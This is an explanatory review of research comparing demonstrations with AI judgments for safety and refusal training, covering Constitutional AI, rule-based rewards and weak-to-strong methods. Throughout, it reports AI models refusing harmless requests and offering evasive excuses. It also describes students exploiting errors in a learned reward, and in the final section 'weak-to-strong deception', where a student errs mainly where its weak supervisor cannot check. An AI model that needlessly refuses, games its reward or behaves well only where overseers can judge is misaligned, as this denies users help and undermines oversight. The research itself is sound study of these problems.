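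An early and detailed use of scalar judgments in refusal training comes from OpenAI. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a refusal policy into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology", "is judgmental" or "expresses an inability to comply". A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for a response y to a request x is

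R(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(x, y)

where R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is mostly the grader's probability for statement i, and wᵢ is a weight. The weights depend on whether the policy calls for a firm refusal, a gentle one or an answer. Mu and colleagues fitted them so that an ideal response outscores a flawed one by a margin.

Suppose the helpfulness model scores a needless refusal 2.0 and a good answer 1.5, and the statement "expresses an inability to comply" has a weight of −3 for harmless requests. A competent grader gives that statement a probability of 0.9 for the refusal and 0.05 for the answer, so their totals are −0.7 and 1.35, and the answer scores higher. A grader that can't tell them apart gives the statement a probability of 0.5 for both, which subtracts 1.5 from each score and leaves the refusal ahead.

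In the main experiment, the grader and the student were both roughly the size of GPT-4, so this was not weak supervision. Human reviewers found that the student produced unsafe content in 2.7% of its responses and refused 3.0% of harmless requests. For a student trained on human safety preferences, the rates were 0% and 15.3%. An earlier version of that student refused every harmless request in the test because only a third of the harmless prompts in its preference data came with a refusal marked as bad.

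Mu and colleagues also tried smaller graders, with a medium-sized student trained with about 0.5% of the compute used for the largest model. The table shows each grader's accuracy on the individual statements and how often the resulting reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

| Grader (share of largest model's compute) | Accuracy on statements | Ranking errors, requests to refuse firmly | Ranking errors, harmless requests |
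|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small (0.001%) | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small (0.1%) | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
| Medium (0.5%) | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large (100%) | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The students' safety stayed about the same whichever grader they had, but students with smaller graders over-refused more. This fits the ranking errors, which small graders made mostly on harmless requests. The two smallest graders were weaker than the students they trained, and their weakness led those students to refuse requests needlessly.

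The smallest graders were worse than their accuracy suggests. On most statements, the extra-small and small graders' accuracies add up to almost 100%, as they would if one nearly always answered yes and the other nearly always no. The rewards probably still worked because they used the grader's probabilities, which can carry information even when the yes-or-no answer never changes. The students also had help from the largest model, which wrote the ideal responses they first imitated, and from a large reward model, which scored their helpfulness.

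In another test on the medium-sized student, Mu and colleagues measured the effects of imitation and reward separately, this time with the large grader. Every student in the table below also went through reinforcement learning on the helpfulness reward. The paper's column headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow its text.

| Safety training | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal |
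|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| Imitating ideal responses | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| Rule-based reward | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| Both | 5.5% | 6.3% |

Imitation alone removed less than a third of the unsafe responses but did not increase over-refusal. The reward alone removed almost three-quarters of them but more than doubled over-refusal. Adding the reward after imitation kept most of the safety gain and avoided most of the extra refusals. The large grader that scored these results used the same statements as the training reward, so it may have made some of the same mistakes.

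## What did adding AI judgments to AI-written demonstrations achieve?

Developers often train a student by imitation first and then by preference optimization, as Mu and colleagues did in their last comparison. If the student improves in the second stage, that doesn't necessarily mean judgments teach something demonstrations cannot. The second stage often also introduces a new supervisor, and a better supervisor could produce the same improvement.

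### Constitutional AI

The best-known early method of this kind is *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and trained a harmless assistant by having a language model apply them, without human labels of harmful responses.

The researchers began with an assistant that had been trained with human feedback only to be helpful, so it answered many harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, then had it critique and revise what it wrote. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. When asked to identify what is harmful in its response, it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It is then told to rewrite the response, and it advises against the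 idea. The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random for each round.

Reward models trained on human judgments gave the revisions higher harmlessness scores after every round, but lower helpfulness scores. Bai and colleagues read the responses and found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. Large models revised almost as well without them, though smaller models did better with them.

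In the supervised stage, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, which covered about 183,000 provocative prompts. They mixed in the helpful assistant's responses to about 135,000 other requests to keep the model helpful.

For the reinforcement learning stage, the supervised model wrote two responses to each provocative prompt. An AI judge picked one according to a principle, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response but avoid preachy ones. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgments of harm and on about 135,000 human judgments of helpfulness, then trained the supervised model to maximize the reward model's score.

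If the judge gave response A a probability of 0.7, the reward model learned to predict 0.7, which worked much better than recording A as the outright winner. In a second version, the judge reasoned in writing before it chose. That made its probabilities nearly always close to 0 or 1, and students trained on them gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6.

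### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers talked to the models, saw responses from two of them at each turn, and chose the better one. Bai and colleagues converted about 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess.

The reinforcement-learning model ranked first on harmlessness, followed by a model trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm, then the supervised model, and finally the helpful-only assistant. The supervised model was also less helpful than the two models trained on human feedback. Imitation therefore removed some of the harm, and adding AI judgments removed considerably more with little loss of helpfulness.

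The human-feedback model often refused with a stock phrase, which the reinforcement-learning model almost never did. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the human-feedback model said it was unable to respond, while a model trained on AI judgments discussed careers. This is a published example, not a measured rate of over-refusal, but a good refusal policy answers questions like this.

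The comparison with human feedback isn't quite fair, though. In these tests, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The human-feedback model learned from earlier judgments that probably rewarded evasive refusals, because the instructions then covered only harmlessness. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this. When they scored harm on an absolute scale from 0 to 4, both the human-feedback model and the reinforcement-learning model became less harmful during training. So part of the reinforcement-learning model's lead probably reflects how it declined requests, not how much harm it avoided. This problem doesn't affect the gap between the supervised and reinforcement-learning models, because neither learned from human judgments about harm.

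Too much reinforcement learning made the model harsh towards users, or led it to add phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to provocative prompts. It presumably added them because the reward model had learned that such phrases accompany good responses. In one example, the model answers a prejudiced question about trusting Asians by suggesting that the user seek therapy. Principles that discouraged over-reacting seemed to help, as did using 16 principles instead of one.

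The judge and the student both had 52 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show that a weak judge can train a strong student. On 438 test pairs, judges of that size were slightly less accurate than a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human judgments. Larger judges were more accurate, so a judge much smaller than the student would probably have made more mistakes.

### When the judge is stronger than the teacher

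Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that many of the gains credited to AI judgments came simply from switching to a stronger supervisor in the second stage of training. Popular training sets contained demonstrations from GPT-3.5, while the judgments came from GPT-4, the stronger model.

To test this, they trained a range of base models, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek, on about 46,000 requests from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the imitation runs, the student copied a response to every request. In the two-stage runs, it copied responses to 10% of the requests and then learned by DPO from a judge's preferences between pairs of responses to the rest. Each pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the student, which worked better than two from the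 student. Limiting imitation to 10% of the requests did little harm, since Llama 7B barely improved with more demonstrations.

Sharma and colleagues tested the students on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions on which an evaluator model compares the student's response with one from an older OpenAI model. They used the same model as evaluator and judge, which should have helped the two-stage students because those students had trained on its preferences. The table gives the results with GPT-4 as the judge.

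| Demonstrations from | Judgments from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | None | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Win rate more than 10 points higher, except on Llama 7B, which gained much less |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as or better than the row above on every base model |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than GPT-4 demonstrations alone |

The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. Almost all of the apparent benefit of the judgments came from using a stronger model to judge responses than to write the demonstrations.

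The final version of the paper also tests reinforcement learning (PPO) in place of DPO. On Mistral 7B, Sharma and colleagues found that PPO raised the win rate by at most 3.4 points over imitating GPT-3.5, compared with 14.4 points for DPO. Imitating GPT-4 beat both, but the paper's figure of about 20 points could be either the gain from imitating GPT-4 or the amount by which PPO fell short of it. The PPO result is weak evidence against reinforcement learning in general, because the experiment used little compute and the best run used the highest learning rate they tried.

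### Why copying can win

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulated student that has only 100 possible responses, ranked by quality. The teacher's responses cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Copying the teacher brings the student to roughly the teacher's level. Preference optimization improves the student but leaves it well short of the teacher, even with accurate judgments, because the pairs being judged come from the student and almost never include a response as good as the teacher's.

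The exact solution for reinforcement learning with a drift penalty shows the size of the effect. Suppose the ranks of the student's responses follow a bell curve centred on 40 with standard deviation s, and the reward rises by k for each step up in rank. Multiplying that curve by exp(r/β) keeps its width but moves its centre to

40 + s²k/β

The simulation used β = 0.1. With k = 0.025, the centre moves to 65 if s = 10, but only to about 46 if s = 5. A student whose responses vary little therefore gains little from any judge, as in the toy model, where the gain was proportional to p(1 − p). A lower β would in theory move the student further, but the student would then start to exploit errors in the learned reward.

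This explanation doesn't fully fit the real experiments, where each pair included a response from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the student therefore did see excellent responses during preference optimization. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-4 usually preferred its own responses to the student's, in which case DPO would teach much the same thing as copying them.

The student's base model also mattered more than the response pairs. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on pairs containing their own responses and on pairs containing each other's. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own pairs and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral's was 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. Swapping the pairs changed each model's win rate by 2.6 points, while the two models differed by 23.5 points when trained on the same pairs.

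These experiments measured how well models follow instructions, not whether they refuse correctly. The evaluator may also give higher scores to text like its own, which would help student models that imitated it. Sharma and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, and suggest AI judgments may still be a cheap way to teach safe behaviour.

### Does the criticism apply to Constitutional AI?

The Constitutional AI result applies only in part here. Models of the same size wrote the demonstrations and judged the responses, and in the version with written reasoning, the helpful assistant did both, so a much stronger judge can't explain why the reinforcement learning stage helped. The reward model also scored new responses throughout training, whereas the DPO experiments used fixed pairs.

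But the two stages differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning drew on about four times as many prompts as the supervised stage and used human judgments of helpfulness directly. Several of the principles for judging responses warned against preachy or accusatory ones, while the principles for critique mostly asked the assistant to find and remove harm. A fairer test would have trained another model to imitate a larger set of good demonstrations, such as the revisions that the judge ranked highest. The study is good evidence that judgments from an equally large model can improve a student that has already copied such a model, but it doesn't show that imitation had reached its limit.

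A fair comparison of imitation and preference optimization therefore needs a demonstrator and a judge of equal strength. In the toy model, suppose a student copies a teacher that writes good responses 60% of the time, then trains for one round with a judge that is right 90% of the time. The student now writes good responses 79% of the time, and an experimenter might credit the judgments with the 19-point gain. But if the judge can also write good responses 90% of the time, copying the judge would have brought the student to 90% straight away. Training on judgments overtakes copying the judge only in the second round, when the student reaches 92%.

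A writer and a judge of the same size may not be equally strong, and even a single model may judge better than it writes. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first disabled the models' tendency to refuse by removing one direction from their activations. Then they had each model critique and revise its own responses to 90 harmful prompts, without further training.

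The two Llama-based models removed much of the harm. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice it, and some critiques suggested improvements to the harmful response. Yet all four models scored fairly well on multiple-choice questions about safety. Qwen2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether a described act was wrong, but could classify harmful situations when given options. Such a model might give useful judgments on pairs of responses even though its demonstrations would teach the student to comply. The contrast may be smaller in ordinary models, because removing the refusal direction also damaged the general abilities of Gemma-2 and especially Qwen2.5.

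### Other experiments on safety

A Google study reports one of the largest safety gains from AI judgments, but its judge was much stronger than the model being trained. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the smallest PaLM 2 model with judgments from the large version. Human evaluators rated 88% of its responses harmless, compared with 76% after training on human judgments and 64% for the starting model. A bare refusal would also count as harmless. The starting model had learned to follow instructions but had not been trained on demonstrations chosen for harmlessness. The 24-point gain is therefore evidence that AI judgments can make responses less harmful, but it doesn't show whether they work better than demonstrations from the same judge.

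Lee and colleagues did test judges of the same size as the student, but on other tasks. On summaries, evaluators preferred the trained student to its starting model 68% of the time with a judge of the student's size, and 71% with the large judge. On helpfulness, the student's starting checkpoint judged each response by rating it from 1 to 10, and evaluators preferred the trained student 66% of the time. This is encouraging, because a model that improves by following its own ratings must have been able to recognise better responses than it usually wrote. It is less clear that this holds for refusals, since the model may have misunderstood the requests it is judging.

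The closest recent replication of Constitutional AI has the same mismatch between teacher and judge that Sharma and colleagues found. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, had Llama 3-8B critique and revise its own responses to harmful prompts, then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 revisions. The fine-tuned model wrote new responses in pairs, GPT-4o chose the less harmful one of each pair, and the model was trained with DPO on about 5,000 of these pairs. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on a general conversation test fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10.

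Both figures are measured from the model before any safety training. Without results for the model trained only to copy the revisions, we can't tell how much of the 29-point improvement came from Llama's demonstrations and how much from GPT-4o's judgments. One of the printed verdicts is a little worrying. When a user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history, one response declines because the question would take too much research, and the other explains why robbery is serious. GPT-4o prefers the first. Its instructions for that comparison mentioned only toxicity and bias, so they gave it no reason to penalise a poor excuse.

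The final model also tended to repeat polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traces this to the supervised stage, where many of the revisions ended in repeated emojis. If that is right, training on judgments from a much stronger model did not remove a fault that the student had copied from a weak demonstrator. Zhang suggests having a stronger model clean up the revisions first, which would narrow the gap between teacher and judge.

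Experiments that test each stage separately give conflicting results on which is better. In *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025), which trains models that take images as well as text, the average rate of safe responses across three kinds of jailbreak was 43.9% before training, 81.6% after reinforcement learning alone, 90.2% after SFT alone and close to 100% after both. On the hardest attack, the rate was 59.5% after reinforcement learning alone and 90.5% after SFT alone. In the experiment by Mu and colleagues, the reward alone did better. Neither experiment controls for the relative strength of the demonstrations and the reward, so either ranking could reflect the quality of the supervision rather than the method. The side effects of imitation also vary. *Beyond SFT* found that safety demonstrations often lowered reasoning models' scores on difficult science and mathematics questions.

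One way to reduce the mismatch is to let the same judge check the demonstrations. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a pipeline in which a model reads a written safety policy and produces its reasoning and a response. A reward model that also has the policy filters these examples, and the student learns, without seeing the policy, to reproduce the ones that pass. The same reward model then scores the student during reinforcement learning. Because the demonstrations have already met this judge's standard, a gain from reinforcement learning is less likely to come from better supervision. Yuan and colleagues used a similar filter for GPT-5, whose demonstrations also included partial answers that leave out dangerous detail. But OpenAI's announced results for deliberative alignment compare the finished o1 model with GPT-4o and other companies' models, so they don't show how much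 each stage contributed.

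## Which did better when the same weak models supplied the supervision?

The simplest way to give the demonstrator and the judge equal strength is to use the same weak model as both. In the few experiments that come close to this, neither imitation nor preference optimization consistently did better on harmlessness. Learning from weak judgments beat copying weak-written responses on one dataset and lost on another. In the most controlled experiment, DPO on weak judgments added little or nothing to imitation. The largest gains came from combining demonstrations with preference training or selection, though the combined methods often had more information to learn from.

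### Copying a weak model or learning from its scores

Lyu and colleagues compared their own method, MACPO, with six simpler ways of training the student, Llama-2-70B. The weak teachers were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The researchers took 10,000 training examples from each dataset. They trained the teachers on good answers from one half and gave the student only the questions from the other half.

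A public reward model then scored the students' responses from 0 to 100. The table shows each method's best round on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and on PKU-SafeRLHF. Every method except the first two used DPO.

| Method | Who supplied the training signal | HH-RLHF, harmless part | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Weak teachers wrote the responses | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Confidence-loss baseline | Weak teachers and the student wrote the responses | 59.3 | 50.8 |
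| RLAIF | The Llama-2-7B teacher scored pairs of responses from a 70B model | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| RLCD | Untrained Llama-2-70B wrote one response to a "good" prompt and one to a "bad" prompt | 59.2 | 55.5 |
| SPIN | A weak teacher's response always beat the student's own | 58.6 | 55.5 |
| Self-rewarding | The student scored its own responses | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| MACPO | A weak teacher's good response beat a bad one from a copy of the student | 70.3 | 63.5 |

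Comparing plain imitation with RLAIF comes closest to directly comparing a weak teacher with a weak judge. RLAIF beat plain imitation by 7.8 points on PKU-SafeRLHF but trailed it by 2.1 on HH-RLHF. When Lyu and colleagues ran RLAIF for two more rounds with fresh responses, its HH-RLHF score fell from 56.4 to 53.0, while its PKU-SafeRLHF score barely changed.

The comparison puts the judge at a slight disadvantage because Lyu and colleagues had trained the Llama-2-7B teacher to write good answers but not to score them. Tao and Li's judge was far smaller but had been trained on tens of thousands of human judgments. Lyu and colleagues also don't state which version of the student the DPO baselines started from, so we can't tell whether RLAIF's scores include the benefit of an earlier round of imitation.

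The weak models don't seem to have contributed much in either role. RLCD used no weak model, yet it matched or beat plain imitation on both datasets. Self-rewarding replaced the 7-billion-parameter judge with the 70-billion-parameter student, which raised the score by only 1.4 points on HH-RLHF and 1.2 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Like plain imitation, SPIN trained on responses written by the weak teacher, but it used them as the preferred responses in DPO pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it scored 4 points higher than plain imitation after one round and 10 points lower after two. It probably fell behind because it always treats the teacher's response as better than the student's, which is often wrong once the student writes as well as the teacher.

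GPT-4o also compared MACPO with each baseline on 100 prompts per dataset. It did not compare the baselines with one another, but its judgments fit the reward model's scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, MACPO won 83 comparisons against plain imitation and lost 2, but won only 49 against RLAIF and lost 16. On HH-RLHF, the two baselines did about equally badly against MACPO, which won 76 to 10 and 76 to 8.

Human graders with undergraduate degrees compared MACPO only with RLCD, self-rewarding and the confidence-loss baseline. In every pairing, they preferred MACPO more often than the other method. The closest result was against RLCD on HH-RLHF, where MACPO won 50 of 100 comparisons and lost 23.

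None of these tests measured over-refusal. Lyu and colleagues publish responses to a user who asks for the meanest thing one could say to hurt someone. The student trained by plain imitation replied with an insult. The RLAIF student listed several insults and added that nobody should use them. MACPO's student gave no examples and explained the damage such language does. Lyu and colleagues rate this response best, but it would not help a novelist who needed a line for a cruel character.

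### How MACPO combines demonstrations with preferences

MACPO first trains the student to imitate a weak teacher, then trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. All three teachers answer each question, and the preferred response is the answer to which the student assigns the highest average probability per token.

To get the rejected response, the researchers trained weak models on bad answers, had one of them answer the questions, and trained a second copy of Llama-2-70B to imitate its answers. This "negative student" then wrote a bad response to each question. This is meant to move the student away from mistakes it would be likely to make and towards good answers it would not have written.

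Each response is labeled chosen or rejected based on its source, and nobody judges the finished pair. This could teach over-refusal. If a teacher needlessly refuses the question about mixing cleaning products and the negative student answers it, the student being trained learns to prefer the refusal.

The student then trains on

L = L_DPO + 0.2 · L_SFT

where the SFT term applies only to the preferred response. It keeps raising the winner's probability after DPO's own push has weakened.

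After each round, the teachers learn from the student in the same way. Each teacher trains on pairs in which the student's response is preferred to a bad one from a negative copy of that teacher. The improved teachers then generate the preferred responses for the next round.

| Score | Plain imitation | MACPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | 58.5 | 59.2 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
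| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.4 | 61.2 | 63.4 | 63.5 |

On HH-RLHF, almost all of the gain arrived in the second round, after the teachers had learned from the student. On PKU-SafeRLHF, most of it arrived in the first. Lyu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, and the student did worse in each case:

- With the teachers frozen after their initial training, the student's scores were lower.
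- With its own good responses as the preferred ones, the student began to get worse in the second round.
- With rejected responses from the weak teachers instead of its own negative copy, the student's scores dropped substantially.
- With a single weak teacher, the student got worse after the second round.
- With a randomly chosen teacher's answer instead of the least surprising one, the final score was 62.5 on HH-RLHF, compared with 70.3, but only 0.4 points lower on PKU-SafeRLHF.

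The last result suggests that a good part of the gain on HH-RLHF came from using the stronger student model's own predictions to select the weak-written text it learns from, by choosing the answer it rates least surprising.

The teachers may also not have been very weak writers. On 100 helpfulness questions, their responses scored between 42.3 and 42.9, while the student's scored 38.0. Unlike in most weak-to-strong experiments, the student apparently still did worse than its teachers after imitation. The teachers had learned from correct answers and the student had learned from the teachers' answers, so the student could probably benefit from learning from them again on this task.

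MACPO's lead over the baselines doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization, because MACPO also had bad answers that the imitation baseline lacked, more teachers than RLAIF, and improved demonstrations in each round. A student that only imitated the improved demonstrations might have done nearly as well.

### One small model as both writer and judge

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They trained one copy of a small model to write responses and another copy to judge which of two responses was better. They first trained a larger student model to imitate the written responses, and then put it through several rounds of DPO. In each round, the student wrote new pairs of responses and the small judge picked the better one in each pair.

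In one of their tasks, Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B on 9,500 ordinary instructions and 500 unsafe ones with refusals. The researchers showed the judge both refusals and answers for every training instruction, so it couldn't learn that one kind of response always wins. The other tasks were mathematics and database queries, and the largest student had 70 billion parameters.

On every task, imitation alone made the students better than the weak models that wrote their demonstrations. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the students worse. To find out why, Ye and colleagues replaced the weak judge on the mathematics task with one that always picked the correct answer. With that judge, DPO improved the student, so the problem was the quality of the judgments.

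They explain this in terms of β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With perfect judgments, a small β worked best because the student could move far from the errors it had copied. With weak judgments, a small β let the student exploit the judge's mistakes, and the student's accuracy fell. A large β prevented this but kept the student close to a starting model that was full of copied errors.

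Their alternative uses the judgments to improve the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train one student on each half.
2. Have each student answer the questions from the half it did not train on, so that it can't repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Ask the weak judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration where the judge prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the dataset per round.
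5. Train a new student from scratch by imitating the updated dataset, and repeat.

Suppose 50% of the weak model's demonstrations and 60% of the students' new answers are good, and the judge picks the better of two answers 70% of the time. If the quality of one answer is independent of the other's and the judge can replace any number of demonstrations, 65% of the demonstrations are good after one round. This is close to the toy model, in which a student imitates whichever response the judge picks.

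Label refinement beat DPO in all four pairings of task and models, including the one with refusals. It needed the judge to work, because replacing the same share of demonstrations without consulting the judge made the students worse, even though their answers were better on average than the text they replaced. Ye and colleagues suspect that training on unfiltered model output degrades a model over time.

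Label refinement also beat DPO when the supervision came from people who had one or two minutes to write a response and less than a minute to compare two, though this test left out unsafe instructions.

The refusal result has limits. The test combined 300 ordinary instructions with 278 safety questions, so the student could have raised its overall score by improving on the ordinary instructions without refusing any better. GPT-4o compared each response with a reference answer, which was a one-line refusal for every safety question, so these questions don't measure over-refusal. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might use the same judgments better. Osooli and colleagues also compared four training pipelines, but they were studying the risks of weak supervision.

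### Copying the change in a small model

A weak model can also supervise without writing responses or comparing them. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, trained a small model with DPO, measured how much this had changed the probability of each response, and taught a larger model to make a similar change. Their loss, WSPO, is

L_WSPO = (1/|y|) · ( γ log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] − log[π_w(y | x)/π_w⁰(y | x)] )²

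Here π₀ and π are the large model before and during this training, π_w⁰ and π_w are the small model before and after DPO, and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The loss is zero when

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · [π_w(y | x)/π_w⁰(y | x)]^(1/γ)

If DPO made a refusal twice as likely in the small model, with γ = 1 the large model learns to make it twice as likely. With γ = 0.5, the target is four times as likely. With γ = 0.1, the value Zhu and colleagues used, the target is 1,024 times as likely, or as close to that as possible, since a probability can't exceed 1. A small γ amplifies whatever the small model learned from DPO, including any tendency to refuse needlessly.

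Unlike Tao and Li's method, WSPO keeps the size of the change in probability, so it can learn from single responses. The responses don't have to be good. A student trained on the rejected half of a preference dataset still improved on a general chat test, from 34.4% to 40.3%.

On HH-RLHF, the small model was Qwen2-1.5B and the student was Qwen2-7B. Two other models judged how often the student's response was better than the one people had preferred.

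| Training of the 7B model | Win rate, GPT-4o mini as grader | Win rate, Qwen2.5-72B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred responses | 38.8% | 41.7% |
| Imitation, then DPO on human judgments | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Imitation, then WSPO from the 1.5B model | 61.8% | 66.5% |

WSPO beat DPO by about 4 points with each grader. The lead is modest, since results varied by 2 to 3 points between measurements with GPT-4o mini. The comparison shows that a model a fifth of the size can pass on what it learned from good judgments with little loss. It doesn't test unreliable supervision, because the small model had learned from human judgments.

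Part of WSPO's advantage may come from amplifying the change it copies, rather than from anything special about the small model. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues made a 7B model copy the change that DPO had made in the same 7B model. With γ = 1, it scored 10.9% on the chat test, about the same as DPO's 11.2%. With γ = 0.1, which amplifies the change, it scored 15.3%.

The grading is also weak evidence about refusals, because graders had to consider which response minimized harm while responding appropriately, but the final question in their instructions was which response was more helpful. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the loss with safety in mind.

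### The same methods on instruction-following

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reran several of these methods with the same students. The 3-billion-parameter weak models had already gone through DPO, and the students were instruction-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The table averages the students' scores on two instruction-following tests. ConG, the paper's own method, favours words that alignment made more likely.

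| Training of the student | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitating the weak model's responses | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitation with the confidence loss | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| WSPO | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| Tao and Li's method, with the weak model as judge | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| Imitating ConG responses | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitating ConG responses, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Learning from the weak model's judgments improved the students by 6 to 8 points, while imitating its ordinary responses improved them by less than a point. Imitating the ConG responses, which came from the same small model, did better than either. So the quality of the demonstrations mattered at least as much as the choice between imitation and preference optimization.

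Adding DPO after imitation gave each student almost 5 more points. Each preference pair used the weak model's ConG response as the winner and the student's own response as the loser, much like SPIN's pairs. This worked here, perhaps because the ConG responses were better than anything the students could write at that point.

WSPO did worse than no training in this rerun, whereas Zhu and colleagues reported large gains on similar models and the same two tests. The rerun doesn't settle which result is typical, because WSPO depends on the choice of γ and the researchers who reran it were comparing it with their own method. The tests reward good answers but never a correct refusal. The students already followed instructions before this training, which makes it harder for them to gain from a smaller model's text. A strong model that already refuses sensibly could well have the same difficulty.

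### Asking a weak model for criticism

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires even less of the weak model. The weak model reads the strong model's answer and suggests a direction for revision, such as checking a missing condition or making the response safer. It doesn't have to write a better answer or decide which of two answers is better.

The first test involved no training. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, answered a question, a 3.8-billion-parameter version criticized the answer, and Phi-4 revised it. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on difficult science questions.

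It isn't clear how much the critiques contributed, because Jin and colleagues didn't test Phi-4 revising its answers without them. In one control, they reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find any, and accuracy on IFEval still rose to 68.3%. Much of the gain may therefore come from getting a second attempt. Large models in Constitutional AI also revised their responses almost as well without critiques.

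For training, the strong model writes eight answers to each question and the weak model critiques each one. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. They then train the strong model, when it doesn't see the critique, to give each token of its original answer the probability it would have given if it had seen the critique. PolicyAlign does the same with a written safety policy in place of the critique.

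IFEval accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but finished at 39.3%. The 68.7% and 42.7% figures are each the best of many checks on the test questions, so they are probably slightly too high.

Jin and colleagues did not test refusals, and their filter would be hard to apply to them because a program can't check whether the user should have received an answer the way it can check a response's word count. Without that check, repeated feedback from an overcautious weak critic could lead the student to refuse harmless requests. The student might ignore bad feedback because it understands the request better than the critic, but training would need a way to determine when it was right to do so.

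### Demonstrations that include reasoning

Imitation may also determine whether a student can later learn from weak rewards. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. They weakened the supervision by giving the model only eight problems, making 70% of the reference answers wrong, or rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often.

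Before this, some copies of the model were trained to imitate full written reasoning and others to imitate only the final solutions to the same 43,500 problems. The copies trained on reasoning then improved with only eight problems and with the majority-vote reward, while most of those trained on solutions alone did not. When most of the reference answers were wrong, only a copy that had been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before imitating the reasoning improved substantially.

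This is only an analogy for refusals. The reasoning demonstrations all ended in correct answers, so they were not weak supervision, and a borderline request may not have one right answer as a mathematics problem does. But Rahman and colleagues found that the models that failed often reached correct answers through reasoning that didn't support those answers. A student that has copied a weak teacher's refusals without any reasons might have a similar problem. It might refuse the right requests in training because of their wording, and a weak judge's approval would then reinforce its reliance on wording.

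## Does the student behave well only where the judge is competent?

A student could respond well wherever its judge understands the request and badly everywhere else. A developer who used the same weak model to check the student would see little wrong. Yang and colleagues found signs of this pattern, which they call weak-to-strong deception, in every set-up they tried. When they gave a student a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness, many of its new mistakes were on cases that its weak supervisor could not judge well but a model of its own ability could. "Deception" is a strong word for this, because simpler mechanisms could produce much of the pattern and the experiments don't show a student hiding anything.

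### Deciding what each model knows

Yang and colleagues took three sets of 4,000 pairs from CAI-Harmless, a dataset that marks one response in each pair as less harmful. The weak model learned from correct labels on the first set and then labelled the second, and the student trained on those labels. They tested on the third set. The models ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, with two OPT models in between.

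The researchers define a model's confidence on a pair as the probability it gives to the correct response being the better one, and they count the model as knowing the pair if its confidence is at least 0.75. For a reward model, that means scoring the correct response at least 1.1 points above the other. All other pairs count as not known, including those where the model barely prefers the correct response and those where it strongly prefers the wrong one.

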